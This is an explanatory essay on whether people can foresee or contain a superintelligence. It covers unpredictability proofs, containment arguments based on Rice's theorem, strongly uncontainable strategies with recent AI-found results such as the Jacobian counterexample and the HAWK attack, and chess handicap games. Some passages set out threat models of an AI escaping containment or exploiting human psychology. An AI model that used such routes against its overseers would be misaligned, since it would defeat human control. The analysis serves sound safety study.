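If a chess program is deterministic, it always produces the same move from the same input. An engineer with a second computer can then predict every move by running a copy slightly ahead of the original. The engineer doesn't have to be a grandmaster, because the copy computes the moves. Yampolskiy's inference from equal decisions to equal intelligence therefore fails in this case, but Arbital's version avoids the problem by excluding machine aid. This method would be harder to use on an AI that acts in the world, because the copy would need the same inputs as the original, including the replies of everyone the original dealt with, and any random numbers it used. The copy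 would also be a second superintelligence, so reading its output could expose the engineer to the danger they were trying to foresee.

A beginner with no computer can predict some of the best chess player's moves. When there is only one legal way out of check, every player takes it. A schoolchild can predict a superintelligence's answer to 17 × 24, provided it is trying to answer correctly. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes an exception for simple cases, such as a fixed program for noughts and crosses, which a programmer can verify from its source code. The paper focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a safety method that worked there would also work on easier ones.

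People can also predict one another's decisions without being equally intelligent. A physicist's husband may know exactly what she will order in a restaurant and understand nothing of her research. Correctly predicting someone's decisions is evidence of equal ability only if it extends to situations where ability makes a difference.

It is possible to predict a system's overall behaviour without predicting its details. Physicists, for example, can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. Yampolskiy cites another example from Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. For some of these grids, there is no quicker way to find the exact state after many steps than to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into larger blocks and found simpler rules for the blocks that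 predicted the large-scale behaviour but not the details.

Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such proofs, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) mark this proof as not fully rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They add that it doesn't rule out "occasional imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions", and ask how much predictability would be enough.

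A narrower version of the proof works. Suppose a person could name a chess engine's move in every position, without help and within the time allowed. The person could then score as well as the engine by playing those moves. If the engine scores better, the person must sometimes predict the wrong move, and playing at least some of those wrong moves must lower the person's score.

Prediction errors needn't be frequent to matter. Someone who correctly predicts 98 of every 100 chess moves will still get at least one wrong in more than half of forty-move games, and a single bad move can lose a game. A person could therefore foresee nearly everything a superior opponent does and still be a much weaker player. Foreseeing most of a dangerous AI's actions is almost as bad as foreseeing none, because one unforeseen action may be enough to cause the harm.

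Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. He gives no evidence for this, and it fails in noughts and crosses, where no winning move will surprise an observer who knows perfect play, however large the gap is.

His conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible does not follow from the proof, because people can be certain of some things about actions they can't predict. A bishop that starts on a light square will stay on light squares whatever moves the engine finds. Anyone who approves the design of a system more intelligent than they are has to reason in this way. In Arbital's terms, the system's actions may appear in that reasoning only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action it might take". The chess example is easy because the engine can't change the rules that constrain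 the bishop. Nobody knows how to write rules that would constrain a superintelligence's actions in the world as reliably.

### Rice's theorem and the harm checker

Some researchers look for a firmer limit in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

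In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any such property that some programs have and others don't. No program can check all other programs for such a property and always be right. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code's text, such as the number of lines, which a program can easily count.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to safety. It describes a hypothetical function, Harm(R, D), that returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. A containment system could use this function to decide whether to let R run.

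"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" argues that there can be no program, Harm, that always determines whether another program will harm people. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I, runs T on I in isolation, and, if T stops, runs a routine that harms people. Deciding whether HaltHarm is harmful therefore means deciding whether T stops, and Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Determining whether this version of HaltHarm is harmful would settle Goldbach's conjecture, a problem in number theory from 1742.

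To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Checking the superintelligence would then mean checking every program, so they conclude that nobody can compute a complete solution to containment.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem.

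Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting problem, and that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. Engineers also prove that some restricted kinds of program are correct, such as those for scheduling trains. But Alfonseca and colleagues think that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. CSER disagrees, arguing that engineers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

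One of the paper's examples now supports CSER. A busy beaver is a very simple computing machine that writes more symbols on a blank tape before stopping than any other machine with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians knew them only for machines with up to four states. The best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but there were about 40 others that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved the remaining cases and proved that the record could not be beaten, although the general problem remains undecidable. According to *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), every algorithm for the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases, but an algorithm can still answer some.

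A developer who trains thousands of AIs and wants to keep only the safe ones could use a checker that approves the programs it can prove safe and rejects all the others. Rice's theorem allows this even for arbitrary programs, because it rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. The checker would reject some harmless programs, as airport security does when it confiscates bottles of water. In practice, it might not approve any highly capable AI. Somebody would also have to define "harm" precisely enough for a proof, a problem that Alfonseca and colleagues assume is already solved.

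Strictly, these theorems apply to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, someone could wait and see which happens, but this is of little practical help because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

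As support for the premise about foresight, the computability argument's main weakness is that it doesn't depend on how intelligent a program is. It applies equally to very stupid programs, and a superintelligence that tried to check every program written by humans would face the same limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that another of Yampolskiy's proofs, about control, would similarly apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to self-control. Vinge's principle describes a disadvantage that only the less intelligent side has, and a limit on all computation can't explain that difference.

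CSER says that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. It objects only to treating the difficulty of predicting advanced AI as a mathematical impossibility.

### How much stays predictable

Vinge's claim of an "opaque wall across the future" was much stronger than the principle that bears his name. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the claim for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did.

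Bostrom, as quoted by Yampolskiy, was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold". He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. He predicted, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents competed with one another, economics could be used to predict part of their behaviour.

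Bostrom's most ambitious idea was that a superintelligence's values would determine what the world became, because it would have the technology to reshape the world to suit them. Its creators would choose those values, so people could predict the possible futures by listing the values that influential people might hold. Like the prediction about the drive to the airport, this depends on knowing the goal. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only through a serious mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares now expect unintended values as the normal result of training. What can be predicted when nobody knows an agent's goal is a separate question.

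Knowing a superintelligence's goal might not help much in predicting the result. Bostrom asked what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible, and admitted that the answer could be hard to compute. The visitor can picture an airport, but someone who knows only that a superintelligence will maximise pleasure may not be able to picture the universe it would produce.

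The physicist Michael Nielsen, who also took part, called it "ridiculous" to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He argued that an uncertain prediction is still useful if it is better than giving every possible future the same probability. Before the 1996 US presidential election, people could reasonably think Bill Clinton was very likely to beat Bob Dole, even though nobody could be sure.

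Nielsen thought that physics could rule out some futures, such as those with faster-than-light signals or a device that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists proved such copying impossible in 1982 using facts they had known since the 1920s, so people may discover further limits on a superintelligence without learning any new physics. But Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast without a superintelligence. People deciding whether to build one would probably care more about these institutions than about quantum copying.

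In his reply, Vinge said his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Hanson answered that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought the main remaining disagreement was about timing, since most people would accept changes beyond their imagination over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

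How well people can predict a superintelligence also depends on how long they have had to study more capable systems. Chess players have had decades to study engines that beat them, and young grandmasters now train with these engines. Players still can't predict every move, but they have learned a good deal about which kinds of move to expect. People would have much less time to learn this about a superintelligence that arrived a few years after the first system able to outthink them.

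## Strategies that people could not recognise in advance

People may be unable to list a superintelligence's options in the wider world the way they can list the legal moves in chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if an observer can't imagine all its possible strategies. This depends on the domain as well as the agent, since a person can think through every position in tic-tac-toe but not everything that might happen in the wider world.

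An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it knows facts that the observer doesn't know, and can use them in a strategy that the observer wouldn't recognise as effective even if shown it.

Suppose somebody in the tenth century wants to cool a house. They might build it on a hill, or divert a stream through it. A visitor from the twentieth century then gives them the complete design of an air conditioner, which shows a metal box, coiled pipes and a pump. The pump compresses a gas, which becomes hot enough to give off heat outdoors and turn into a liquid. The liquid then evaporates at low pressure in the indoor pipes and takes heat from the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature, or what could drive the pump, has no reason to prefer this design to the stream, and would have discarded it even if they had come up with it themselves by luck.

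People in the tenth century didn't know the physics behind an air conditioner, but they could have learned it if someone had taught them, because their brains were much the same as those of people today. No lesson would explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would have strategies that people couldn't follow even with an explanation.

### Finding a solution and checking one

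A person can find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn, and will succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. When checking is this easy, people can leave the search to a machine far more capable than they are and still be sure of the result.

The householder can check the air conditioner too, but only by running it and noticing that the room gets colder. Strong uncontainability therefore matters most when trying a plan could itself do harm, so that people have to judge it beforehand.

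A trial also checks only for what the tester thought to look for. From around 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators and later air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, and anyone could feel that the machines worked. But nobody knew that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked it out in 1974.

We can sort real cases by whether people could have predicted the solution, whether they could recognise it as a solution when they saw it, and whether they could explain it afterwards. Strong uncontainability requires that they couldn't recognise it.

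### Move 37 and a circuit without a clock

AlphaGo's developers trained it on about 30 million positions from human games of Go, and then had it play against itself. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, higher than professionals would normally play in that position. The chance that a person would choose the move was about 1 in 10,000, according to the program's model of human play. One commentator thought it was a mistake.

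Nobody could prove during the game that the move was good. AlphaGo won, although one win is little evidence about any single move. Players later explained that the stone gave up some territory at the side in return for influence over the centre, and professionals began to play similar moves themselves. Unlike the tenth-century householder, who did not know a relevant law of nature, the experts knew every rule of the game, but they still mistook a strong move for a weak one.

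An experiment that Adrian Thompson ran at the University of Sussex in the 1990s is closer to the air conditioner example. Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used a chip that software can rewire, and limited the circuit to 100 of the chip's cells. He also gave it no clock, the regular signal that keeps the parts of a digital circuit in step. A program tested random wirings on the chip, kept the best, and combined and altered them to make the next generation. After a few thousand generations, it had a wiring that separated the two tones almost perfectly.

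An engineer who saw only the wiring diagram would have had little reason to expect the circuit to work. Its cells react in billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and it had no clock to time the tones. A few cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip, apparently because it relied on physical quirks of particular cells. Checking that the circuit worked took only as long as playing the two tones, but explaining how it worked took years. The analysis that Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published in 1999 accounted for much of its behaviour but not all.

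### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to a new point using formulas built from sums and products of the coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes the space around each point. If it is never zero, points very close together land on different spots. Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be reversed by another polynomial map. With one variable it easily can, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight line.

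On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, posted this three-dimensional map online:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions and in all higher ones. A reader can check by hand that the second of these points gives the right first coordinate, since 1 + xy equals −1/2 there and the coordinate comes to −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

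According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge found the map with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem. The post did not give the prompt or the running time. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that it was not a one-line prompt, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that one of the company's internal models had found essentially the same map on its own.

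In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, says that somebody had already verified the result in the proof-checking language Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a separate proof, dated 20 July, in another checking system, Isabelle.

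Fable must have narrowed its search for a counterexample enormously. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, was unimpressed, telling reporters that there are a lot of polynomials and that machines can check them more easily than people can. But checking alone would not have been enough. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant of such a map could have degree 18. All 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients would then have to be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Even if each of these 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try.

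Blumberg also complained that the counterexample teaches mathematicians almost nothing, but this complaint soon became outdated. On 20 July Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, also found with AI, and Tao published a more elementary one the next day. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different pairs produce the cubic (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3), for example, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. If the linear polynomial never shares a root with the quadratic one, it stays clear which root belongs to which polynomial when the pair changes slightly, so the multiplication can be reversed locally but not overall.

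The conjecture requires an ordinary three-dimensional space, which these pairs do not yet form. Tao showed by calculation that a well-chosen slice of them does, but said he had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for this. In *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) gave a general criterion, found without AI, that covers this step.

Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, derives essentially the same map with elementary algebra, which bears on whether people could have found it themselves. He fixes one of the three polynomials, assumes a simple form for the other two, and takes the simplest option at each step until only three unknown numbers remain. But he had already seen the map and based his starting point on one of its features. Although he had worked on the conjecture since 1985,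 his first reaction to a closely related approach was that it was "too much to hope for".

Mathematicians also had some warning that the conjecture might be false. Gao (2026) recalls in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that Sergey Pinchuk had already built a two-dimensional map on the real numbers that sends different points to the same place, although its determinant is never zero. The map did not disprove the conjecture because its determinant was not constant.

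### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from its supposed sender. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers. They started from a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with very many dimensions, and disguised it. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to recognise the original lattice behind the disguise.

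Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked the scheme. Several copies of the model worked together in a sealed-off environment with mathematical software and the published research. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

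The copies found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier work had proved that a quick way of finding such a symmetry would allow an attack, but not whether one could be found quickly in HAWK's lattice. One copy rejected the idea too early. A second copy made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it from the competition.

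Anyone can check the attack by running its code. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the code takes a few hours to recover the key of a deliberately weakened version of HAWK. The post adds that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics.

People had almost found the weakness in HAWK themselves. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's co-designer Léo Ducas says three or four earlier attacks came very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only one modest step was missing, though steps tend to look more modest once somebody has taken them. A human reached similar results later the same week, but a search is easier for anyone who knows there is something to find.

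Mythos Preview's other result was much harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and its 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds. Researchers study weakened versions to learn how much margin the full cipher has. The model at first reported that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher encouraged it, it found a way to speed up the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. This took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. They were not cryptographers, so specialists might have been faster. The researchers could not check the method by running the attack, because it would need 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under the same secret key.

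### Which cases show the strong form

| Case | Predicted? | Recognised when shown? | Explained afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner, tenth century | No | No | Not for centuries |
| Move 37 | No | Not at first | Largely |
| Evolved circuit | No | Only by running it | Mostly, after some years |
| Jacobian counterexample | No | Yes, within a day | Yes, within weeks |
| Attack on HAWK | Nearly | Yes, within hours of running it | Yes |
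| Attack on seven-round AES | No | Yes, after nearly a month | Yes |

The 2026 cases show that people had failed to find an answer, but not that they were unable to recognise one. Only the evolved circuit clearly resembles the air conditioner, because the circuit's success depended on physical details missing from the engineers' diagrams. Move 37 is a borderline case, because everything needed to judge it follows from rules the players knew.

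This is only weak evidence that strong uncontainability is rare in AI, because an AI-found theorem usually makes headlines only after somebody has checked it. If a model produced a correct result that nobody could check, people would file it with the many wrong ones. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* observes that most of the exciting recent results in mathematics came with a machine-checkable proof or a simple counterexample, and that experts had to spend a lot of time on the rest.

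An opponent also doesn't normally show its plan to anyone beforehand. HAWK's reviewers would have recognised the attack immediately if shown it, but this would not have protected users if HAWK had been in service and a criminal had found the attack first. People can be caught out just by failing to think of a strategy in time. The strong form matters more to someone who hopes to stay safe by reading an AI's plans and approving only the good ones.

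### Arguments for and against strong uncontainability

One argument for expecting the strong form is that people understand some domains poorly. The usual example is human psychology. It is complicated, much of it is unknown, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. A more intelligent agent might find ways to influence people that would look useless to them if described beforehand.

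Another argument generalises from history. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen or recognised the methods of the twentieth, even though, as Yampolskiy notes in quoting this argument, both groups were the same species. Each generation has had to revise what it thought it knew, so it would be odd if the present one were the first to have the laws of nature exactly right.

The air conditioner example is historically accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. The twentieth century also had a thousand more years of experiments to draw on, and much of the physics behind the air conditioner came from patient measurements of gases. A superintelligence that started with today's knowledge would reason far better than people but would not, at first, have better measurements. It would be strongly uncontainable from the outset only if existing data contain important facts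 that people have missed. The HAWK attack suggests that published research contains combinations of ideas that people have overlooked, though people could recognise that one once they saw it.

Some domains, however, are understood well enough to rule out certain strategies in advance. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but do not change their nuclei. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so no chemical recipe will turn lead into gold, however intelligent the chemist. Alchemists expected such recipes but not air conditioners, so new knowledge can rule strategies out as well as add them. But a limit like this applies only under its stated conditions. Particle accelerators do turn lead into gold, in minute amounts, because they act on nuclei.

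People can use well-tested physical laws to reject a plan that needs a perpetual motion machine, but they can't work out from the laws alone which physically possible plans will succeed. This is why new drugs still need trials on patients.

The lack of any sign of alien visitors is also weak evidence that even the most capable agents can't do some things, such as travel faster than light. If physics allowed such travel, an older civilisation would probably have discovered this, and its members might have reached Earth by now. The evidence is weak because there may be no other civilisations. It bears only on powers that would be visible across space, so it doesn't rule out an alien method for persuading people or breaking into computers, which would leave no trace that astronomers could see.

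The two sides can both be right about different domains. An agent might be strongly uncontainable in persuasion and fully containable in tic-tac-toe. But Arbital notes that even a tic-tac-toe program runs on a physical computer, and it might reach the world outside the game by switching the computer's transistors so that they act as a radio. Layzell and Jon Bird reported a related result in 2002. They used a search like Thompson's to look for an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal, but one of the resulting circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The experimenters had not considered that the search could produce a radio.

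### Surprise from less capable systems

The process that produced Thompson's circuit and the accidental radio altered wirings at random and kept the ones that scored well, so it was not intelligent in any ordinary sense. It found strategies engineers had not imagined because it tried things on real hardware that no engineer would have bothered to try. Arbital points out that a system can be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable to them, because it can search a part of the possibilities that they handle badly. Most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

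People can surprise stronger opponents too. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol played a 78th move that AlphaGo had assigned a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Its model of human play had assigned about the same probability to AlphaGo's move 37. Lee won that game but lost the match four games to one, so comparing the players' most surprising successful moves would have wrongly suggested that they were equally strong.

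According to Vinge's principle, greater intelligence leads to unpredictability, but unpredictability does not imply greater intelligence. Better evidence of superior intelligence would be repeatedly outperforming people attempting the same tasks, across many kinds of problem.

Weaker systems therefore already pose part of the problem that the premise about foresight describes. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* warns that current models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A reviewer who doesn't understand a plan can't tell from their own confusion whether it is brilliant or wrong. If they reject every such plan, they will be safer but will also reject plans that would work, such as the one for the air conditioner. If they approve plans because the system has often been right before, they are trusting its record and its goals rather than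 checking its work.

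## How much strength can make up for less intelligence

The third premise of the argument is that an advantage in strength does not reliably make up for lower intelligence. It matters because the world's armies, power stations and factories all belong to people, who might hope to win by force against an opponent whose plans they can't foresee. Nobody can test the premise on a superintelligence, but chess provides a small-scale test. Players of very different skill sometimes use *piece odds*, a handicap in which the better player starts with pieces missing. The missing pieces stand for a disadvantage in strength, and skill at chess stands for intelligence.

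### The Elo formula

If the opponent's Elo rating is D points higher than the player's own, the player can expect to score

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings, D is 0 and the expected score is one half. A player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and a player rated 800 points below can expect 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

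The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. A player who scores a share s of the game points has played as if rated 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)) rating points above the opposition. Adding this difference to the opponents' average rating gives a *performance rating*.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal measured how many extra pieces an amateur needs to beat Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish was rated about 3549 and titotal about 1100. For that 2,449-point difference, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about 1 in 1.3 million at equal material. Nobody could play enough games to check this, and titotal thought the real chance was even lower, roughly that of hitting a bug in the program.

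With an extra queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten by avoiding bad blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set is worth 39 points and a set without a queen is worth 30. Once all the knights and bishops have been exchanged, the totals are 27 and 18, and the lead has grown from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. Exchanges also leave the program with fewer pieces to set traps with.

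When Stockfish started without its two bishops, each side won two games. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but removing one helped the amateur far less. The amateur lost about 20 games before drawing one and played about 30 more before winning one, a win rate of about 2 per cent. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late, so in the opening the amateur was effectively facing Stockfish with equal material. By the time the amateur could use the extra rook, the program had usually won back most of what it was missing.

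titotal used these results to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a far more intelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought there was no point in going into the details because the amateur could not expect to win. The same reasoning would make it obvious that Stockfish wins without its queen, and it lost nine games in ten. There must also be some imbalance that no amount of skill can overcome. The best engine in the world cannot win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

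An extra chess piece is worth more to a stronger player. titotal quotes an estimate by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who now helps to run handicapped engines, that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster) and about 600 to a player rated 1800. It is worth perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. A side therefore needs some skill to benefit from superior strength.

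Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 300 rating points to a player rated 1100. But a 2 per cent score against Stockfish corresponds to a rating of about 2870, so the extra rook apparently added about 1,770 points to the performance of a player rated 1100. Part of the discrepancy may come from applying the formula to such a large rating difference. The rest suggests that Stockfish used its skill poorly when it started a rook down.

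### An engine trained for handicaps

An ordinary chess program searches for the move that does best against the best possible replies. If it starts a queen down, every move loses against those replies, and nothing in its search favors the move that a human would find hardest to punish. It may even exchange pieces, which is what the human wants.

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the alternative with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks at random can't be outguessed, but gains no advantage over an opponent who always picks rock. Picking paper every time would beat that opponent, but they might notice and switch to scissors.

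Some versions of Leela, the engine of the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, now take this kind of risk. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the developers trained them on games in which an earlier version started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players. The best-known engine that imitates human players is Maia, which learned from human games on the website Lichess. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) reports that Maia predicts the exact move a person will play up to 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent for Stockfish.

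The retrained Leela avoids exchanges even when this worsens its position, and it plays for pawn structures that people have little experience with. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that an engine giving odds often has to fall even further behind, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to create chances.

More computation alone did not solve the problem. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested Leela without its queen against a fixed opponent. With an ordinary search, Leela won 23 per cent of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35 per cent at 800 positions, and only 25 per cent at 20,000. Deeper searches assumed better replies from the opponent, so Leela rejected traps that the real opponent would have fallen into. Joshi's method searches the opponent's replies only briefly and then fixes the probability of each, but keeps searching Leela's own moves in depth. With this method,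 Leela won 37, 58 and 82 per cent of games at the same three search sizes, and its rating against people online rose by about 150 points.

Leela's retraining had already brought a large improvement. Playing without a knight in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Komodo Dragon, another top engine, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at the same odds. If the grandmasters were about equally strong, the difference between Komodo's score of 33 per cent and Leela's 83 per cent corresponds to a gain of about 400 rating points.

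Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) rates Leela without a queen at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. The amateur titotal, who beat Stockfish nine times out of ten when it played without a queen, had a Lichess rating of 1600 for games of moderate length. If both ratings use the same scale, titotal could expect to score only 9 per cent against Leela at its lowest rating. Stockfish's results were a poor guide to how well a chess program can play without a queen.

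### Jerusalem and the effect of thinking time

On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, though it was playing at blitz speed (a few minutes per game) and handling up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

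Counting draws as halves, Leela scored 18 + 4 = 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, and its opponents scored the other 9. The formula then gives

400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155.

The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela's performance rating was 2166 + 155 = 2321. This is roughly the level of a FIDE master, the title below international master. With only 31 games, chance could easily have moved the figure anywhere between about 2220 and 2460. Most of the players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the true figure may be towards the upper end of that range.

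The players had to be very accurate to win. On Lichess' measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, nobody won with less than 97 per cent accuracy, and some players lost with more than 90 per cent. Leela typically kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its deficit, so that one serious error by the player could make the game close.

Leela did much better at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. This gave it a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moves quickly at any time limit, so extra time mainly helps its opponent. By the Elo formula, a player who could score 50 per cent against Leela with 90 minutes on the clock would score only about 3 per cent with three minutes.

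Thinking time may not account for the whole 600 points. Leela performed about 100 points better against the titled players in Jerusalem than against the field as a whole, and the blitz opponents were much stronger still. According to Leela Chess Zero, Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when it is still well behind. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and give Leela another chance to win.

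| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem field, average 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14 points to 20 |

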